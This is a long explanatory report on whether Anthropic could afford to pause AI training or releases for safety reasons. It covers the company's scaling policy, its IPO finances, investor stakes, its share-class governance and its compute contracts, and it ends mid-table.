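# Could Anthropic afford to pause? Investor stakes, compute contracts and revenue growth

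## The kinds of pause and Anthropic's finances in brief

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that write text and computer code and carry out tasks for users. Former employees of OpenAI, now its main rival, founded it in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board.

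Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, an Associated Press report, put the proceeds at $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. A week before the sale, Anthropic had told investors that its research had reached one of its own danger thresholds. By the end of the month, it had postponed one training run and stopped the general release of new models.

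Anthropic says it will slow or stop work on AI systems it cannot make safe. It has also signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard on the amended prospectus of 2 November. Most of these payments fall due over many years. If Anthropic judged a model too dangerous to train or sell, whether it could afford to stop would depend on what it stopped and for how long.

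### Four kinds of pause

In this report, a pause is a deliberate stop made for safety reasons. Its four forms differ mainly in how soon they reduce Anthropic's income.

In delayed training, Anthropic postpones or suspends a training run but keeps selling its existing models and can still release any it has already finished. Revenue therefore continues at first, and the loss comes months later, when the next model reaches the market late. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the current delay on 30 November, saying the company had moved the pre-training of its next model (the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic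 would extend the delay if its safety work fell short by January.

In a withheld release, Anthropic finishes a model but doesn't sell it, or sells it only to a restricted group. The company still sells older models and can keep training new ones, but it has already paid to train a model that now earns little or nothing. It can also still use the model internally, so this kind of pause protects more against misuse by customers than against whatever the model might do inside Anthropic. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep pace with development.

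On the same day, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to improve future ones. In the same essay, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait limits one internal use of a model but does not stop training or sales, so it is not one of the four kinds of pause.

If Anthropic withdraws a model that customers already use, its income falls at once. Those customers either move to another Claude model, which saves part of the revenue, or go to a competitor. Training can continue. In a full halt, both training and sales stop, and Anthropic loses almost all its income.

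Anthropic would have to keep paying its suppliers and staff in all four cases. It obtains most of its compute (the chips, servers and data-centre capacity used to train and run models) under long contracts. According to The Indian Express, it owes its largest suppliers minimum payments largely regardless of how much capacity it uses, subject to some exceptions, an arrangement usually called take-or-pay. A company that delays training still has its usual revenue to put towards these bills, while a company in a full halt has only its savings.

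### Anthropic's present policy on pausing

Anthropic sets out when it would pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for deciding which safeguards its models need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic had promised from the start to pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite of 24 February 2026, arguing that a developer who paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits it to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first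 is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In all other circumstances it "would strongly consider pausing".

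The two promises leave many situations uncovered. If Anthropic is level with a careless rival, it has no lead to give up and no careful competitors to match, so neither promise applies and its managers would have to use their own judgement. A pause would also be most dangerous commercially in this situation, because the rival could take Anthropic's customers. The word "delay" suits a training run or a release that has not yet happened. "Pausing deployment" could include taking a model off sale, but Anthropic does not say when it would do so.

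Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated research and development. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, in a second amendment to its prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of the filing and finds that Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

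METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to unpublished Anthropic data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, the reviewers calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling, and most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. If the November determination is right, Anthropic has met or nearly met the first half of the condition for a promised delay. The second half, clear evidence that no competitor is close, looks much harder to meet because Anthropic is in a tight race with OpenAI.

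The policy may change again. The Standard reported that Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus of 2 November that it was considering requiring human review for decisions in some research and development processes. Ten days later, Zinner found nothing on the company's policy page newer than an August risk report, so version 3.4 was still in force then. The measures of 30 November are voluntary and sit outside the policy. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

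### How Anthropic earns and spends its money

Anthropic sells access to its models in three main ways. Developers and companies connect their own programs to Claude and pay for what they use. Individuals and firms subscribe to Anthropic's applications, including the Claude chatbot and Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their cloud customers.

Usage-based payments made up around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Some large customers have committed to minimum spending for a year or longer, but the rest can lower their bills by using Claude less. If a pause took a model offline, usage-based revenue from it would stop that day, while subscribers who had paid for the year would be slower to leave.

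Most of Anthropic's financially important customers are businesses. Financial Express, citing the amended filing, reported that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. The five largest accounts provided about 21% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 36% in the first. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so stricter enforcement would reduce revenue even without a pause.

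Anthropic's largest expense by far is compute, which it uses to train new models and to run finished ones in response to customers' requests. Running finished models, called inference, produces the revenue. Delaying training doesn't interrupt inference and may even free some chips for it, but withdrawing a model leaves inference capacity idle unless customers switch to another Claude model.

In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Financial Express puts the nine-month increase at $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion and a slightly higher share of revenue than in the first half. The third quarter raised that share. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the quarter's operating loss to $5 billion of extra capacity taken on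 under short-term commitments. Anthropic would not necessarily have earned $4.4 billion without that capacity, since some of the quarter's revenue probably depended on it.

Anthropic has few employees for a business of its size. It had about 5,300 at the end of September, and its revenue over the preceding twelve months was more than $6.6 million per employee. Cutting jobs would therefore cover little of the compute bill during a long pause.

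The table gives the latest published figures. The cash figure comes from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and the valuation comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The first-quarter results are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter results.

| Measure | Amount | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | January–March 2026 | Subtraction, from The Indian Express and The Standard |
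| Operating result | Loss of $1.67 billion | January–March 2026 | Subtraction, from the same two |
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | April–June 2026 | The Standard |
| Operating result | Profit of $974 million | April–June 2026 | The Standard |
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | July–September 2026 | The Standard |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million | July–September 2026 | The Standard |
| Net loss | About $104 billion | January–September 2026 | Financial Express |
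| Cash and cash equivalents | $112.4 billion | 30 June 2026 | Mint |
| Short-term investments | $19.3 billion | 30 June 2026 | Mint |
| Debt | $6.2 billion | Reported November 2026 | WFTV |
| Purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | Filing of 2 November 2026 | The Standard |
| Part of these due within a year | $69.8 billion | Twelve months from 30 September 2026 | The Standard |
| Fully diluted valuation | About $1.5 trillion | 18 November 2026 | Inquisitr |
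| Share price | $98.85 | 30 November 2026, early trading | The Straits Times |

A fully diluted valuation is the share price times all shares, including those that options and employee awards would create. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives an annual run rate of about $68 billion, so buyers in November valued the company at roughly 22 times that figure. Few investors would pay so much for a company they expected not to grow.

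### Why the net loss says little about ability to pay

Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion over nine months, and running the business cost about $1.3 billion more than that. This operating loss is much smaller than the net loss for the same period, which was $104 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that lets the investor take one share, now worth $100, instead of repayment. If the share rises to $300, the note is worth $300 to the investor. If the company carries the note at its current value, it must then raise the debt on its books by $200 and record a $200 loss, even though it has paid nobody. When the investor takes the share, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller fraction of the company.

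As Anthropic's valuation climbed, it recorded a $72.4 billion charge of this type on financial instruments that can convert into shares. That charge made up most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. The operating loss was $693 million, and the remaining seven to eight billion dollars also fell outside the operating result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as in effect already converted, which would make the loss a record of past success with investors. If a pause frightened the market while such notes were outstanding, the same rule would record the fall in valuation as a gain.

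Mowshowitz goes further and calls Anthropic profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Cash flow can exceed the operating result because some expenses, such as share awards to staff, use no cash when the company records them. But Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the year's three reported quarters, so "close to break-even" describes it better. The Associated Press, in the report that WFTV carried, is too pessimistic when it infers from the accounting losses that the company has limited means to service its debt. Anthropic owes $6.2 billion, and in June it held more than twenty times that amount in cash and short-term investments.

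Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a far heavier burden than its debts to lenders. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the shares in the November offering, which raised about $79 billion before fees at $83 each. With the June balance of $131.7 billion, it would have about $211 billion, minus its net spending since June. That would cover the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 three times over, but it is less than a quarter of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised in total.

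## Who owns Anthropic and what shareholders can demand

Anthropic raised most of this cash from investors. The two largest, Amazon and Google, also rent it compute and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Since the November listing, they have together owned more than a quarter of the company. Neither has a vote at shareholder meetings, so they would have to object to any pause in some other way.

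### Amazon's stake

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which draws on Amazon's quarterly filings, counts $8 billion in convertible notes between 2023 and the end of 2025. Amazon then invested $5 billion in April 2026 and another $5 billion in May in non-voting preferred stock, whose holders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) also gives a total of $10 billion for that quarter. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) counts only $5 billion for 2026 and seems to leave out the May purchase.

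When Amazon announced the April investment, it promised up to $20 billion more. According to AllMind, Amazon invested $5 billion of that in May, and the other $15 billion remains on offer until 30 months after the listing, or about May 2029. Anthropic can draw each part only after Amazon has delivered an agreed amount of computing capacity, so the timing depends on how fast Amazon builds data centres and installs chips. Delaying training or withholding a release would not obviously cut Anthropic off from the money, although the detailed milestones are not public.

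Amazon's notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on when it invested. Both prices seem to account for the share split of 17 September, when Anthropic turned each share into ten, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026). Amazon exchanged some notes for preferred stock early in 2026, and at the listing it converted more of its holdings into 1.92 billion non-voting ordinary shares, or 14.7% of the company. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

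Amazon did not convert all its notes because of an ownership cap that it chose not to waive. Infobae and Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* both put the cap at 12%, which seems inconsistent with a holding of 14.7%. Clubic describes it as a limit on converting notes, so shares that Amazon acquired in other ways may not count towards it. While Amazon keeps the remaining notes, it is formally a lender as well as a shareholder, but it would gain nothing by asking for repayment because every few dollars of the loan can be converted into a share worth almost $100.

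At the 30 November price of $98.85 a share, Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $190 billion. The shares it could still obtain through its notes were worth about $154 billion more.

Amazon has already reported part of this increase as profit. Its results for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic (Amazon, 2025). The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years was half-built* reports a gain of roughly $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when an Anthropic funding round led to notes being exchanged for preferred stock. AllMind found that Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter because new investors had paid a much higher price in May. Amazon (2026) reported slightly lower net income for July to September than a year earlier, and attributed the drop mainly to the previous year's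 Anthropic gain.

Before the listing, Amazon revised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock mainly when a funding round set a new price. Anthropic's shares are now priced every trading day. If a full halt or a withdrawn model lowered that price, the loss would probably reduce Amazon's profits in the same quarter, although Amazon would have paid out no cash.

### Google's stake

Sources disagree on the dates of Google's payments. Infobae reports $2 billion in 2023, $10 billion in 2024 and a promise of up to $30 billion more. Fortune (2026) dates the last two to April 2026, when Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Because the sums match so closely, Infobae probably has the wrong year for the $10 billion. Google then spent about $10 billion on shares in a private placement, a sale to selected buyers held alongside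 the public offering.

These payments add up to about $22 billion. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic has not published a total for Google's investment, according to AllMind. Infobae counts the placement towards the $30 billion promise, which would leave up to $20 billion still to be paid.

According to Clubic, Google was due to hold 1.79 billion shares after the listing. That count assumed a price of about $74 a share, and at the final price of $83, Google's $10 billion bought about 15 million fewer. Google now owns roughly 13.7% of Anthropic, up from 12.6% before the listing, and its stake was worth about $175 billion on 30 November. It is not allowed to own more than 14.99%. This cap could matter in a pause, because if the share price fell, each billion dollars Google invested would buy a larger percentage of the company and Google would reach the cap sooner.

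Google's parent, Alphabet, has also recorded gains on Anthropic. Augment Pulse, a newsletter, cites a Fortune report that higher valuations of Anthropic produced roughly half of Amazon's and Alphabet's recent AI-related profit gains. This estimate is second-hand but consistent with Amazon's own accounts.

### The November share sale and the other investors

Google was one of seven buyers in the $26 billion private placement. Clubic names the others as Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Google and Nvidia each took about $10 billion, so the other five invested about $6 billion in total. All seven make chips or supply computing capacity. They paid the same price as the public, and the purchases depended on the listing going ahead.

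Microsoft and Nvidia were already investors. In November 2025, Microsoft had promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Part of the two companies' investment came in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. The size of their current stakes isn't public. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus identifies only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders and doesn't name those with less than 5% unless they were selling.

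Several investment firms also own stakes worth billions. Asianet Newsable collected earlier press estimates that put ICONIQ Capital's stake at about $17 billion and Menlo Ventures' at about $14 billion. Menlo had invested about $1 billion since 2023. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested about $4.5 billion.

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. It then charged $83 and, according to The Tech Portal, raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to about 980 million. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. The sale and the placement together raised $107.3 billion.

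Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal. Adding the proceeds from both sales brings the total to about $237 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever the company has spent since.

Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). New shareholders will therefore make money only by selling their shares for more than they paid, which gives them a direct interest in growth.

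### What investors have thought Anthropic was worth

Before the listing, Anthropic's valuation was based on the price per share that investors agreed to in its funding rounds. The valuation depends heavily on which shares are counted. Counting only shares outstanding, which are those that already exist, gives a lower value than a fully diluted count.

| Date | Valuation | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
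| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Funding round | AllMind |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Funding round | AllMind |
| November 2025 | $350 billion | Reported after the Microsoft and Nvidia deals | Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | Funding round | AllMind |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Funding round, fully diluted | AllMind; basis calculated |
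| 18 November 2026 | About $1.1 trillion | $83 a share, shares outstanding | The Tech Portal |
| 18 November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $83 a share, fully diluted | The Tech Portal |
| 30 November 2026 | About $1.3 trillion | $98.85 a share, shares outstanding | Calculation |
| 30 November 2026 | About $1.8 trillion | $98.85 a share, fully diluted | Calculation |

The conversion prices of Amazon's and Google's notes give a rough starting point for valuing Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. A share that an investor could get for $2.09 was worth 47 times as much on 30 November 2026. Some of that gain may reflect favourable terms for early lenders, so the conversion price is an imprecise measure of the whole company's value.

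The May valuation of $965 billion must be fully diluted. Forge's *Anthropic stock* gives a price of $589.01 a share for that round, or $58.90 after the split. At that price, $965 billion implies about 16.4 billion shares, but only about 13 billion were outstanding even after the November listing. The May valuation should therefore be compared with $1.5 trillion, not $1.1 trillion. That 55% rise still overstates the May investors' gain, because it includes the new money Anthropic had just raised. The share price rose by 41% between May and the listing, and by 68% between May and 30 November.

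Investors and analysts have not agreed on what Anthropic is worth. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and reached $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, before falling to about $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal found early estimates from a fair value of $92 at the research firm Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. Most of the difference presumably comes from assumptions about growth. Some investors may also pay less because Anthropic has obligations to people other than shareholders, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the sale. If they did, the price already reflected some risk of a pause.

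### Following one vote through the share classes

Suppose a pension fund owns a million Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, which carry one vote each. The fund wants Anthropic to end a training delay, so it asks other shareholders to support a resolution telling the board to start the training run.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which earn the same money as Class A shares but carry no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares make up 33.9% of Class N, so that class has about 5.7 billion shares. Class A has roughly 7.5 billion. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally convert to Class A and the buyer could vote.

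Even if every Class A shareholder backed the pension fund, the resolution would fail without the founders' support. Class A shares have 49.9% of the votes on general matters. Founder LLC owns the single Class F share, which has the other 50.1%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use that share. Four of them can therefore decide its vote. Anthropic cannot weaken their position by issuing more Class A shares, because the prospectus rules out any dilution of Class F, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

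The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express lists individual holdings for them that add up to 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. If they could vote all of these, they would have about 61% of the total vote.

The pension fund might try to replace the directors instead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the only Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, where the founders again have 50.1%, so public shareholders can't elect any director whom the founders and the Trust both oppose.

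The Trust cannot directly order a pause or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says the Trust can only elect and remove directors, who can then make such decisions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names the two current members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It also says Anthropic used an exemption for companies controlled by one shareholder to place its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations.

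Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain special matters. The number each employee receives depends almost entirely on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most votes. A joint vote of founders and employees could in principle restrain a Trust that wanted a full halt, or one that had appointed directors who refused to stop.

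These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from shareholders if the leaders want to pause, but do not require them to pause. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If the founders and directors all preferred to keep training, a shareholder who wanted a pause would be as powerless as the pension fund.

Founder control will eventually end. KSL reports that once most of the co-founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the board.

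### What an investor who opposed a pause could do

A vote would fail unless at least four founders agreed with the investor. A takeover would face the same obstacle, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors. The investor would have three other options.

An investor could sue over a pause. Under Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, however, directors of a public benefit corporation meet their duty to balance shareholders' interests against other interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A board that had documented a serious danger before delaying training or withholding a release should pass that test easily. A full halt of several years would be harder to defend, but judges would still be reluctant to decide how safe an AI model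 must be.

Under Section 367, plaintiffs can bring such a case against a listed company only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the latest price, $2 million buys about 20,000 shares, which is more than most individuals can afford but a small holding for a fund. Shareholders who think Anthropic has been too careless can sue under the same rule, so a lawsuit could also push the company towards a pause.

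A disappointed buyer might claim instead that the prospectus was misleading. Anthropic tried to protect itself against this. It told investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its structure could produce decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mowshowitz thinks the document as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. A plaintiff could cite that tone, but would find it awkward to claim surprise at a risk Anthropic had disclosed.

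Selling is much easier for shareholders who bought in the public offering. Most earlier shareholders agreed to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a set period. According to The Tech Portal, it lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the shares. About 3.6 billion shares may come onto the market earlier, in stages. Amazon and Google each own far more than 0.5%, so they may be unable to sell much of their stock before November 2027. If Anthropic extended its current training delay through the winter, these two investors, which have the most to lose, would have little chance to sell.

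A sale between shareholders takes no money out of Anthropic, but the lower share price means the company would later have to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Raising $10 billion at $98.85 a share would take about 101 million new shares, less than 1% of those outstanding, and at half that price it would take twice as many. Even then, Anthropic could raise a considerable sum as long as buyers believed that the pause would end.

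Shareholders' remaining option is to refuse new money. Based on the published figures, Amazon and Google have promised at most $35 billion that they have not yet provided. This is about half of what Anthropic must pay under its purchase and lease commitments in the next year, but only about 15% of the cash it had after the share sale. Losing the money would not force Anthropic to resume a delayed training run within a few months. But a full halt lasting years would use up Anthropic's savings, and it would then have to ask these same investors for help. Even without a pause, the prospectus warns that Anthropic may need more financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu.

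### Pressure without a vote

Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic without using shareholder votes, because they supply the computing capacity on which Claude runs and bring in a large part of Anthropic's income. When a company uses Claude through its Amazon or Google cloud account, the cloud provider collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. This route accounted for 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or $2.16 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar.

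The share has fallen only slightly since then, but the amount is far larger. Clubic puts the share, which now includes Microsoft, at about 44% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out to about $14.6 billion.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that relying on so few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest" and might reduce its access to compute. It also raises the possibility that a displeased partner could, as far as the contracts allowed, promote a rival's model to its customers or give Anthropic a lower priority for new chips. Amazon and Google are not known to have done either.

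Amazon's three roles give it different interests in a pause. As an owner, it gains or loses about $1.9 billion for every dollar that Anthropic's share price rises or falls. As a supplier, it has more protection, since much of what Anthropic owes it is take-or-pay. As a reseller, it could keep some customers if Anthropic withdrew a model, because they could switch to OpenAI on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon sells AI models. Amazon said in its latest results that Bedrock had added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well as several Claude models.

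Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. A long delay in training Claude's successor would reduce the value of Google's shares in Anthropic, but it would also give Gemini time to win customers. Google might therefore object less strongly to a delay than a shareholder without a competing model.

Amazon and Google could also survive a collapse in Anthropic's share price, though it would embarrass their managers and wipe out some of their reported profits. Using market values from 16 November and the expected price range, Asianet Newsable calculated that Amazon's stake was worth about 5% of Amazon's own market value, or 9% to 10% if it converted all its notes. Google's stake was worth about 4% of Alphabet's. Both companies have reason to press Anthropic for a short pause rather than a long one, but less reason to punish it and risk losing a valuable customer.

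### What founders and employees stand to lose

The people who would decide on a pause have most of their wealth in Anthropic. Each co-founder holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options. At $98.85 a share, these holdings are worth about $24 billion each and $168 billion for all seven co-founders. If a pause halved the share price, each would lose about $12 billion on paper.

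Employees' holdings are harder to measure. Anthropic has about 13 billion shares outstanding and about 18 billion fully diluted. Amazon's unconverted notes account for around 1.6 billion of the difference. The other 3.4 billion or so include employees' options and awards, along with any notes that Google has kept. Some staff have already sold part of their holdings. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

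The lock-ups could give employees a personal reason to avoid bad news during the first year after the listing. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most must wait to sell the rest, and some may be counting on that money to buy a house or pay tax on the shares. This pressure did not stop Anthropic from announcing its training delay on 30 November, 11 days after trading began, but a delay of about six weeks is a mild test.

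Pledges to charity weaken the personal motive to protect the share price. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. If they all do, each will keep about $4.8 billion at the latest price, and halving the share price would cost each of them personally $2.4 billion rather than $12 billion. Someone with more money than they could easily spend may not care much about the difference. Employees have also pledged stock. Kahawatungu reports that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and Mowshowitz says these shares will be non-voting.

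But founders who give their shares away still have a reason to care about the price. If Anthropic's shares fell by half, the causes the founders support would lose about $67 billion. A founder who expected that money to fund vaccines or AI safety research could see a high share price as a moral aim, which might be easier to defend than a wish to be rich. The pledges therefore turn much of the conflict between private gain and public safety into a choice between two public goods. The founders would not gain personally from choosing wrongly, but they may still give the money too much weight because it is easier to measure than the danger.

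## Compute contracts and what is owed for idle capacity

Shareholders who dislike a pause can do little to stop one. Suppliers have a firmer claim, because Anthropic has signed contracts to pay them for years, in most cases whether or not it uses the chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments in its 10 November filing, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. Almost all of this is for compute and infrastructure.

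### Why Anthropic books capacity so far ahead

Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times (2026). It can't rent more chips as soon as new customers arrive, because someone first has to build a data centre, find electricity for it and install the hardware. A large new site may also need a grid connection, network upgrades and extra power generation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

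Competition for capacity is another reason to book early. Anthropic told investors that it expects future demand for advanced AI to be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. A developer that waited until it was sure of its customers might lose the chips to rivals. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) says that Anthropic's largest partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, increasingly regard it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs.

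When Anthropic books compute early, it has to commit before it knows what its revenue will be. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A forecast of tenfold growth would have been about $3 billion too low for that quarter alone. Anthropic also has to guess how much compute each task will take. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it was more efficient.

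In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had booked too little capacity to meet demand, so it took on the $5 billion of short-term capacity that contributed to its operating loss. Rijo quotes the company as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. A company that could not pay such prices would have to ration its service and would lose some customers.

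Booking too much is more dangerous, because the bill stays the same when revenue is lower than expected. Anthropic's compute cost about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, roughly $4.8 billion of it for everything other than the short-term capacity. If revenue had only tripled over the year, to about $4.1 billion, it would not have covered even that $4.8 billion, and Anthropic would still have had to pay its staff and its partners' fees. It had enough cash to survive a quarter like that. But the contracts it has signed since are many times larger, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts them with customers who can leave at any time. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the spending may not bring more revenue or growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

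A long pause would have much the same effect as booking too much compute, because Anthropic would have ordered chips for a model it then decided not to train or sell. Ordering less would not correct this quickly, since bookings are made 12 to 18 months ahead. A smaller order placed in December 2026 would do little to reduce the bill before the beginning of 2028.

### The main contracts

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip. Nvidia and AMD make graphics processors (GPUs), which most AI companies can use. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which Broadcom produces, and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specialised. The less familiar suppliers include SpaceXAI, which is the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX and competes directly with Anthropic, and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia chips.

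The table follows Tom's Hardware's summary of the October prospectus but uses the higher Google figure from the November amendment. A "material breach" is a serious failure by the supplier, and Anthropic can leave only if the supplier does not fix it.

| Supplier | Sum | Term | Chips | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
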